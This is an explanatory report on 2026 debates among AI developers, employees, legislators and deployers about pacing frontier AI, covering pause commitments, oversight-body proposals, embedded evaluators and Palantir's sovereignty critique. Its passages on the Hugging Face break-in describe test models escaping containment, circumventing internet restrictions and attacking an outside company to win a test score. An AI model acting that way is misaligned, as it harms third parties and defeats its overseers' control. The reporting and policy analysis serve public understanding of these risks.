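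These are good reasons not to take a C grade too seriously. They matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. The change is clear from Anthropic's own text, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework let it lower its safeguards if a rival did so first. Google DeepMind had a weaker commitment to drop, since in 2024 it had already allowed itself to take other precautions instead of pausing.

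### How much of the work Claude was doing

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an article about AI systems that help build their successors, by Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The article reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic introduced its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025.

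The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. In March, 130 of Anthropic's research staff had estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, than they would have without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

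Making one task much faster can speed up the whole job only modestly. Suppose writing code is half the work of building a model, and AI makes it eight times faster. The job then takes 0.5 + (0.5 ÷ 8), or about 0.56, of the original time, which makes it less than 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic had already run into this limit because its engineers could not review code as quickly as Claude could write it.

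Claude performed best when someone else had set the goal. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These gains depend on how inefficient the original code is, so they do not mean that Anthropic could train Claude 52 times faster.

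Choosing what to do next is harder to automate, and Anthropic tested its models on 129 such decisions by its own researchers. Staff searched working sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. It preferred the model's step 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview.

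Those percentages come from moments Anthropic deliberately chose because the human's decision left room for improvement. Almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning, so the results do not mean that Claude had better judgment than the researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20 percent of those.

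Together, the two results give a rough estimate of when the model would be a better guide than the researcher. Let *f* be the share of decisions on which a researcher goes wrong, and suppose Mythos Preview wins 64 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. It then wins 0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*) overall, which is more than half only if *f* is above about 0.68. The model would therefore be the better guide only for someone who goes wrong on more than about 68 percent of decisions, and Anthropic's researchers presumably go wrong less often than that.

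The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, because the models faced the same decisions. There were only 129 decisions, so each figure has a margin of error of about eight points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Favaro and Clark called it an early signal. They wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor and might never be able to, but that it could do so sooner than most institutions were prepared for. METR's assessment in the autumn gave outsiders better evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

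### When Anthropic would slow down

Anthropic concluded that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. Nolan's headline, that the company was urging a global pause, is a little too strong. Anthropic wanted the means to carry out a pause, and promised to research them and to organize talks with governments, researchers and other developers.

Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if two things happened. First, somebody would have to build systems that let developers check whether others around the world had slowed, so that nobody could use the pause to get ahead in secret. Second, the other developers at or near the frontier would have to slow down in a way that Anthropic could verify. Labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. They would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides,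 but Anthropic did not propose answers to these questions.

Anthropic wrote "we expect that we would slow down", which is weaker than a promise. It did not say how capable AI would have to become before a pause was necessary, whereas the 2023 policy had tied pauses to tests of particular abilities. The company also acknowledged that a joint slowdown would be hard to verify. Countries took decades to build the inspections and trust behind treaties on nuclear missiles, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

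Anthropic thought a pause by one lab would accomplish much less, because it would mostly change who was in front. It had reasoned the same way in February, but its position had shifted somewhat since Davos in January, when Amodei said a deal with China would be very hard to enforce and wanted to cut off China's supply of chips. In June Anthropic proposed working on the enforcement problem. The two approaches are compatible, though Chinese labs may be less willing to let inspectors in while America is trying to hold them back.

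### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI took a different approach the same week. In a June 3 report, it argued that democratic governments must ultimately make the rules, and that no single "lab, company, or special interest group" should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. Five days later, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist published a fuller plan, *Built for broad benefit*. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that an international organization should eventually coordinate the leading AI projects and let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

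Both companies therefore wanted a way to slow down that did not yet exist. Anthropic wanted developers to be able to check on one another, and said what it expected to do if they could. OpenAI wanted a public body to coordinate the decision, but Altman and Pachocki did not say when OpenAI would slow. OpenAI's approach would give more weight to people outside the industry, who would have to live with the result. It would probably also take longer, since governments would have to create the body and agree on its powers.

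The first of OpenAI's three main goals in the same plan was to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki believed that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research "in tandem with" its staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that this was milder than the October 2025 goal of a fully autonomous researcher by the same date. Altman and Pachocki also expected AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, so OpenAI was proposing a way to slow development while building what it expected to become the main thing speeding it up.

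Altman and Pachocki answered that making AI safe is itself a hard research problem, and that people will need AI's help to solve it fast enough. This is plausible, but an automated researcher can work on making models stronger as easily as on making them safer. The argument works only if OpenAI gives enough of the extra research capacity to safety, and the plan contained no figure for that.

OpenAI's other goals were faster economic growth and a "personal AGI" for everyone, meaning an assistant with broadly human-level abilities. Altman and Pachocki wanted advanced AI to be abundant and affordable. OpenAI's proposal would have appealed more to a deployer than the other one, because it covered access at length and put any slowdown further in the future.

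### Whether the call was self-interested

A week before its June article, Anthropic had confidentially filed initial paperwork to go public. It had recently overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI developer, at $965 billion. Nolan reported that some observers wondered whether the warning was meant to stir up excitement before the sale. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

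The article certainly contained good advertising. A company deciding which coding tool to buy would have been impressed that Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code. But Favaro and Clark also wrote that their productivity figure was too high, and disclosed, though only in a footnote, that the models usually lost to researchers who had chosen well. In January, months before the filing, Amodei had already said he would prefer a slower pace. Anthropic was raising money then too, as Beddoes mentioned on stage. It raises money so often that almost anything it publishes will come out close to a deal, so the timing is weak evidence.

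Another suspicion is that Anthropic wanted to hold back its competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning an attempt to get the government to write rules that suit it. Anthropic rejects the description. The accusation only partly fits the June proposal. A joint pause would have preserved Anthropic's valuable position at or near the front of the race, but the company would also have had to open itself to inspection and postpone the models that its new shareholders were presumably paying for. The proposal covered labs at or near the frontier, so it would not have burdened small competitors as a licensing law might.

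Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. He saw "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how a pause would work. Giansiracusa was right that no joint pause was close. But if he meant that no lab would slow at all, he was too confident, since OpenAI and Anthropic each postponed some training later in the year.

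His doubts about sincerity are harder to settle, because in June the offer required almost no sacrifice from Anthropic. The verification systems did not exist, and a company that expected them never to exist could have made the same offer without any risk. OpenAI's support for an international organization required just as little sacrifice. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and TechRadar suggested that its plan might have been intended mainly to make the company look magnanimous before the sale. Even if both companies were writing for investors, that would not explain why Anthropic offered to slow down alongside its rivals while OpenAI left the decision to governments.

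## July to September 2026: developers ask for a slower pace

On June 17, 2026, the heads of several AI companies had lunch with G7 leaders in France. Altman suggested an international forum to set standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He set out the idea in the Financial Times on July 1, and Hassabis published a different plan two weeks later. Both wanted someone outside the labs to check frontier models. By mid-September, Altman and Amodei were saying that development had to slow.

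### Two plans for checking frontier models

Altman wanted the United States to lead the forum, which would include governments and independent experts. It would set standards, analyze risks and "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He based the idea partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs. Countries would become members by following the forum's rules, Altman (2026) wrote in *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, the Arabic version of the article. Companies in those countries would get reliable access to advanced systems by undergoing regular audits and certification.

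In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed an AI version of FINRA, the private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. His version would work in stages.

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are public.
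2. Developers voluntarily hand over such models up to 30 days before release. Testers look for dangerous skills in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition for selling a frontier model in the United States.
4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

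The body Hassabis proposed would update its tests often, perhaps every three months at first, and eventually write secret ones so that labs could not train their models to pass them. He wanted most board members to be independent and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

| | Hassabis's standards body | Altman's forum |
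|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | American at first, with shared international standards as a later aim | International from the start, led by the United States |
| **Funding** | Mostly from industry | Not specified |
| **Main power** | Testing models before release | Setting standards, auditing and certifying companies |
| **Leverage** | Access to the US market | Access to advanced AI |
| **Slowing development** | Could coordinate a slowdown | Would guard against unsafe racing, by means not specified |

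Hassabis's proposal would put pressure on developers, since one whose model failed would lose American customers, while Altman's would put pressure mainly on customers. Altman did not specify whether the forum would audit only developers or their customers as well, but passing would give access to advanced systems, so he may well have meant to include customers. A Brazilian bank might then need its own certificate, as well as Brazil's membership in the forum, to buy OpenAI's best model. Altman's proposal would have affected deployers more directly than any other from a frontier developer that summer.

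Both kinds of leverage work only on those who need what is withheld. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) writes that a country outside Altman's forum could turn to a Chinese model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which almost equaled the best American models when it appeared in July. Kahn also points out that a government could build a dangerous model for its own army without caring whether it could be sold in America.

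The 30-day review would delay each release but would not by itself slow development. If a lab finished a new model every 90 days, customers would get each one 30 days later, but the releases would still be 90 days apart, and the lab could use the latest model internally during the review. Only the fourth stage would change the pace, and Hassabis did not explain who would order a slowdown or how the body would enforce it.

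Amodei had proposed a stricter arrangement, a federal agency similar to the one that regulates aviation. The agency could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, which compares the three plans.

### Who would benefit from certification

Some developers and deployers agreed in supporting Hassabis's plan. Kahn lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of Box, which stores and manages companies' documents, among those who endorsed it. Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. Block and Box mainly use models that others train, so the tests would be little burden to them and might help them learn more about what they were buying.

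The objection was that certification would protect companies that were already large. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated process, which startups and open-source developers would find much harder. If complying cost every company $5 million a year, for example, it would take 0.01 percent of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion and 10 percent at one with sales of $50 million.

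Hassabis partly answered this by exempting every model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. A small company would face the tests only when it caught up with the leaders, though that is also when it would become a serious competitor. He expected the label of frontier lab to bring prestige, which would give those labs a further advantage if cautious customers came to treat it as a mark of quality. Altman offered no such exemption in his article. If his forum did certify customers, small businesses would have to pass audits to keep using the best models.

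FINRA's record suggests a different risk, that the body would be too lenient with the companies that fund it. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that advises on securities lawsuits. After FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none in the first year, although the consultants found at least 13 that they thought deserved the label. A mostly independent board might reduce that risk. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 pause letter, wanted a clear timetable for making the system compulsory and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

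Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) raised similar doubts about Altman's plan. It recommended accepting the companies' offer only if governments and civil society helped write the standards and somebody could enforce them. Enforcement would be difficult because, as Anthropic had acknowledged in June, training runs are easy to hide.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

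OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face later in July. The models that had escaped from OpenAI's test environment were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing their cybersecurity skills, and the models searched for the answers to the test. According to Nolan, Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion on its own and reported it to the police, days before OpenAI connected it with the test.

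Press accounts disagree about when the escape happened. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* puts it in August, perhaps because OpenAI paused some of its training that month. But on July 21 Kahn had already linked to Hugging Face's account of an attack by an autonomous AI, and by July 28 news reports had named OpenAI's model as the attacker.

Although nobody had asked them to, the models attacked another company while working toward a high score on a test, which is an ordinary goal for a model in training. The victim noticed the attack before the developer did. The pre-release review that Hassabis had proposed that same month would not have covered the prototype.

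It was also one of several such incidents. Kahn describes an earlier case in which an unreleased OpenAI model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions blocking its internet access so that it could post its results on a public website. Anthropic had disclosed similar but less serious incidents of its own.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI risk, says that before the break-in he supported preparing for a slowdown but thought it premature to force one on the labs. Afterwards he thought OpenAI might have to stop some of its work until it had fixed severe problems with its models' behavior, and that its rivals should check whether they had to do the same. Several outside experts told Fortune that the episode may have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not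 confirm this. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it.

Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese model to fight off the attack because the safeguards on American models got in the way of its defense. A company in that position may want developers to handle their prototypes more carefully but put fewer restrictions on their products.

### What the employees asked for

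On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". Without mentioning the break-in, they said they were concerned that AI might soon automate AI research and then advance faster than anyone could understand or control.

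The signers asked for the means to slow down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that they did not want a pause. The signers were vague about which tools they meant. In a comment on his signature, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he wanted to start with more openness about how labs train frontier models and use them internally, and then build ways for countries to verify one another's behavior.

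The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,224 by the next. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list saved on the evening of July 28, when 267 signers were anonymous. The second column below comes from that copy. The third is a slightly later estimate by Andrew Trask, quoted in Mowshowitz's article. Trask compared the number of signers with each company's staff on LinkedIn.

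| Company | Signers, July 28 | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | not estimated |

The share for Google is too high, because signers came from across the company and Trask's staff total of about 10,000 seems to cover only DeepMind. Even so, far more people at these companies signed than the 15 who backed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, though the new request was much milder.

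Senior staff at several of the employers supported it too. Amodei signed, along with the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. Other signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead OpenAI's research; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The most prominent names come first on the list, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk are not among them. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

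Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that AI might at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Meta's chief scientist signed the statement, but Mark Zuckerberg criticized the rival labs' talk of doom the same day.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports several criticisms of the statement. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Others suspected large companies of trying to keep out competitors. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote: "It is their company. They could just stop."

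Sinofsky's point holds for Amodei, who runs a company and could delay its next model, but not for an engineer at Google, who has no such power. The signers answered that competition puts any company that slows alone at a disadvantage, as in the prisoner's dilemma. That explains why a lab would not stop permanently, but it does not rule out a shorter delay, and OpenAI and Anthropic each managed one before the end of the year.

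Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, answered the charge of hidden motives in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026). He wrote that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere, and suspected that people looked for other motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signers meant it. The signers he knew are not a random sample, but his explanation fits the anonymous signatures fairly well, since someone who only wanted to promote a product would have little reason to sign without a name.

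Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the statement was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would start by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording played down the danger, but thought that was why so many people had signed. He was probably right, judging by the response to the blunter statement of October 2025.

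Five weeks later, the politicians who led the writing of three state laws on frontier AI safety asked for more. In a letter of September 4 published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

### Two warnings from inside the labs

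On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about AI systems that may soon be smarter than the people who supervise them (Pachocki, 2026). He called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He did not believe that any lab had solved alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) or monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

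Pachocki expected recursive self-improvement within a few years, according to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that this would not be enough unless other countries and companies also had to meet formal safety standards. This went further than OpenAI's June plan, in which he and Altman had not mentioned OpenAI slowing on its own, but Pachocki did not commit to a date or measurement that would trigger a slowdown.

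Pachocki's company, OpenAI, was meanwhile moving very fast. It had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay. On the day the essay appeared, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Two days later, it announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. These announcements are consistent with the essay, since the models' rapid improvement was what worried Pachocki. But they might lead a reader to ask when the holding back would begin.

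Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly on September 8. He had signed the July statement but no longer believed that either company was behaving responsibly, and accused them of "gambling with our lives". *OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay, & Asimov's Three Laws* (Parekh, 2026) quotes his forecast that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

After a colleague quit in protest, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed in a reply that many researchers at the two companies believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on the way to one.

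Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, and nobody can calculate such a probability from data. It is better evidence of what people inside the labs believe than of what will happen. It also makes it less likely that the warnings are just marketing, because an alignment scientist who says his employer has no plan for its most important problem makes the company look bad.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom Leading the Future had tried to defeat, focused more on companies' lobbying. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts in Massachusetts and other states to weaken or block bills that would have required outside audits.

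### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, four days after Coxon's resignation. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Amodei wrote in a personal capacity, but the essay contained a commitment by Anthropic. Amodei explained that over the previous few months he had become convinced that developers had to improve their models more slowly as well as invest in safety.

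His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He thought this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results, and that developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei accepted that nobody had been hurt and that the damage was minimal, but he was worried because the agents had acted as a group, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable models might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

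The argument depends on models' capabilities growing faster than their behavior improves. If developers corrected the fault within six months, a stronger swarm would not necessarily be more dangerous. Amodei's forecast also assumes that defenses will not improve, although the same models can help companies find and fix weaknesses. Even if he was wrong about the botnet, he had a strong case for treating the incident as a warning to the whole industry, because Anthropic had seen milder versions of it in its own tests.

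Amodei wanted to spend the extra time on alignment research, which he thought had become far more useful since 2023. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Gaining that much time by pacing would take a large slowdown. If the critical level was a year away at the current speed, developers would have to halve their pace to gain an extra year. If it was six months away and they wanted two extra years, they would have to spread six months of progress over 30 months, a fifth of the current speed. Amodei did not give a rate, and he may have had a more distant level in mind than the botnet. But he wrote that progress would "still seem fast", which fits the first calculation better than the second.

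He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer admits a team of them, for example from METR. The team checks that the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and helps to assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this may be legally difficult and need government support.
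- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic was bound only by the first step, which it committed to immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei also asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The second step required agreement from rivals and perhaps permission from governments. The third required cooperation from China and other authoritarian states.

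Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who could check whether it was slowing down, but he left the slowdown itself to steps that depended on others. Evaluators can report publicly whether a lab is keeping a promise to pace itself, but Anthropic had not yet made such a promise. It could train its next model at full speed, and an evaluator could truthfully report that it had broken no commitment.

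This was still a real change from June, when Anthropic had offered to slow down if the other developers did and if someone found a way to check. In September the company itself began to provide part of that method, without waiting for others. A rival that doubts Anthropic's word will be easier to persuade if an outsider has been inside the company for months.

Amodei compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot do. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

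Karpf was right about penalties. If METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise, METR could only report it, and Anthropic decided how much access METR got. Publicity can have some effect, particularly on a company that promotes its commitment to safety and is about to raise money from investors. But it works less well on a company whose customers do not care, which is presumably why Amodei wanted governments to make the arrangement compulsory.

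### How the other leaders responded

Altman had already told OpenAI staff at a meeting earlier that week that the company was considering a slowdown. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes an interview he gave to Fortune on September 11, the day before the essay appeared. Asked why he did not sit down with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to make a plan, he answered, "I think that will happen." He also said that a 10 percent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, and that OpenAI could not push capabilities much further without more progress on alignment and on understanding what its models were doing.

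His reply to the essay was more specific. He agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, called embedded evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too. Reece (2026), a blogger who prefers OpenAI's coding tool to Anthropic's, quotes the reply in *Pacing the frontier* and thought it important that two men who seldom agree had done so. Within a day, both leading developers had promised embedded evaluators, the one step that Anthropic had first taken alone.

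Musk wrote "Dario is right" on X and repeated his view that AI with broadly human-level abilities is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He did not commit his own company to evaluators or to a slower pace in that post. The endorsement was consistent with his earlier positions, since he had signed the 2023 letter and supported California's SB 1047.

Gibson's account of the reactions two days after the essay includes Altman and Musk but not Hassabis. Hassabis's July plan included a body that could coordinate the slower pace he had favored at Davos. In the essay presenting that plan, he also complained that the field was not giving itself "the time and space" to get the next step right. He therefore seemed to agree with Amodei about the problem, but Google DeepMind had not matched Anthropic's commitment.

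On September 21, OpenAI returned to its proposal for a forum. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked for compatible national and international standards, and for common measurements and rules on reporting incidents. Common measurements would help with pacing as well as safety tests, because two labs cannot verify that they are advancing at the same speed if each measures progress differently.

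Two days later Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also said that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. Taken literally, that would forbid OpenAI from training any frontier model, since no developer can show that the risk is zero. He presumably meant that companies should never treat such a risk as a normal part of business. But a rule for when to stop needs a number or a test, and he had so far said only that 10 percent was too high.

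## July to November 2026: how deployers, suppliers and rival developers answered

On July 1, 2026, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, went on CNBC to discuss a deal with Nvidia but instead spent about 20 minutes attacking AI companies. Farrell (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn’t hold back in interview*, reports that Karp described businesses as "livid" because they were "paying for tokens that create no value". He complained about price, data and dependence. Deployers, chipmakers and rival labs discussed the speed of AI development mainly in September, after Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace.

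### Palantir's quarrel with the labs

A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Labs charge business customers for every token their models read or write, whether or not the answer is useful. If an agent fails at a task nine times before it succeeds, the customer pays for all ten attempts. Cheaper tokens don't necessarily lower the bill, because a company whose agents use four times as many tokens at half the price pays twice as much. The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* notes that companies' AI bills have kept rising even as token prices have fallen.

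Karp called these charges a "wealth tax" on business. He also complained that customers were handing over their data and that the labs had oversold their models by presenting them as dangerous to everyone.

Palantir made the same case more calmly in a paper published in early July, "Institutional Sovereignty in the Age of AI". The paper lists 15 steps that companies and governments could take to protect themselves from labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Higgins (2026), in *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI*. "Sovereignty" here means an institution's control over the AI it relies on. A nine-point post on X about a week earlier contains the core of the advice.

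- Keep your data. What a company knows about its own operations gives it an edge over competitors, and sharing that knowledge may give the edge away.
- Own your model's weights. A company can download an open model, train it further on its own records and run it on its own machines, so that no lab can withdraw it or raise its price.
- Stop "tokenmaxxing", Palantir's word for spending as much as possible on AI. The company thinks this habit produces throwaway scripts instead of solid software.
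- Ask why labs charge by the token and not by the value of the result.

Another worry about dependence is that a supplier may compete with its own customers. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, supported Karp and listed Anthropic's products for science, security, law and coding. He wrote that each entered a market that companies building on Anthropic's models already served. A startup that sells a legal assistant based on Claude therefore buys the underlying model from a competitor, which also sets the price.

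Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic replied to Karp directly, though Higgins quotes an unnamed insider at one lab who said Karp "does well talking his own book", meaning promoting his own business. Both labs have policies against training their models on business customers' data. These policies are a reasonable answer to the complaint about data, provided the labs keep to them, but they do not deal with dependence. Without reading any of their contracts, a lab can notice that law firms are buying a lot of tokens and decide to sell them a legal product.

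Palantir did have a commercial interest, as the insider said. On June 29 Palantir and Nvidia had launched a "Sovereign AI Operating System" that runs Nvidia's open Nemotron models inside a customer's own facilities. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* promotes such models as a way for customers to keep control of their data and weights. A company that took Palantir's advice would be a likely customer for Palantir's software and probably for Nvidia's chips. Palantir's second-quarter revenue was $1.9 billion, up 93 percent from a year earlier, and its chief revenue officer, Ryan Taylor, partly credited demand for AI sovereignty, according to CX Today. By November Karp was telling investors that sovereign AI was dividing institutions into "haves and have nots", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp* (2026) reports.

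Consultants, analysts and other software companies also argued about control. Artefact, a consultancy, agreed that sovereignty was a matter of survival for a growing number of companies and countries. TheCUBE Research's *Open Model, Closed Environment* judged that the Palantir and Nvidia product met four of its five tests of sovereignty. The product fell short on the fifth, independence from a vendor, because the model is open but Palantir's software is not.

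Stardog's *Data Sovereignty* (2026) makes this objection at more length, arguing that a company can own all its data and still be unable to leave Palantir, because Palantir's platform defines what the data mean, who may use them and how work gets done. The paper was also advertising, since Stardog sells data software, but some of Palantir's customers had reached a similar conclusion. The Next Web reports that France's foreign intelligence service had dropped Palantir for a French rival.

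If the labs had halved their pace in July, Karp's customers would still have paid the same for each token and depended on the same suppliers. An analysis by SiliconANGLE likewise concluded that the deeper issue was control. A slower pace might have suited Palantir, since an open model that a company has trained on its own records loses value whenever a lab releases something much better, but Palantir did not ask for one. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, agreed in an October interview that effective altruism had turned AI safety into a secular religion. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it has many supporters in AI safety. *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports Sankar's view that people who talk of either utopia or human extinction deny that humans can shape AI and so have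 a duty to engineer it carefully.

Sankar also said that Palantir still worked with Anthropic and "both frontier labs". After a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War left Palantir caught between them, the company put a lot of work into letting customers safely swap one model for another. Easy switching also affects pacing, although Sankar was not discussing that. A customer that can switch models in an afternoon loses little if one lab delays its next release, but a lab that delays alone loses more because its customers can leave easily.

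### Three guests at Salesforce's conference

On September 15, three days after Amodei published his essay, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, hosted Amodei, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on stage at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco. *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Amodei was there to discuss Claudeforce, a new product from Salesforce's partnership with Anthropic. Salesforce also introduced its own model, Koa, built on Nvidia's open Nemotron weights to help AI agents work with customer records. According to *AI progress and responsibility* (Albertson, 2026), Salesforce trained Koa on synthetic data based on nearly 30 years of experience with customers' systems. Salesforce therefore depends on a developer for the frontier model it resells and on a supplier for the specialized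 model it trains.

Asked about pacing, Amodei compared AI to the car industry. He imagined a company that believes it has the best safety record when another carmaker has an accident, perhaps because of its brakes. In ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026), he advises looking at "our own record" first, investing more in safety, and then organizing the rest of the industry to set standards. The other carmaker presumably stood for OpenAI, whose models had broken into Hugging Face.

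虎嗅网's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese business outlet's account, reports that he also told the customers in the room that, by his estimate, businesses had captured only 5 to 10 percent of the value that would be available to them even if models stopped improving. If that share doubled every year, a company that started at 10 percent would need a little over three years to capture all of it, and one that started at 5 percent a little over four. On these figures, slower frontier development would do most deployers very little harm for some time.

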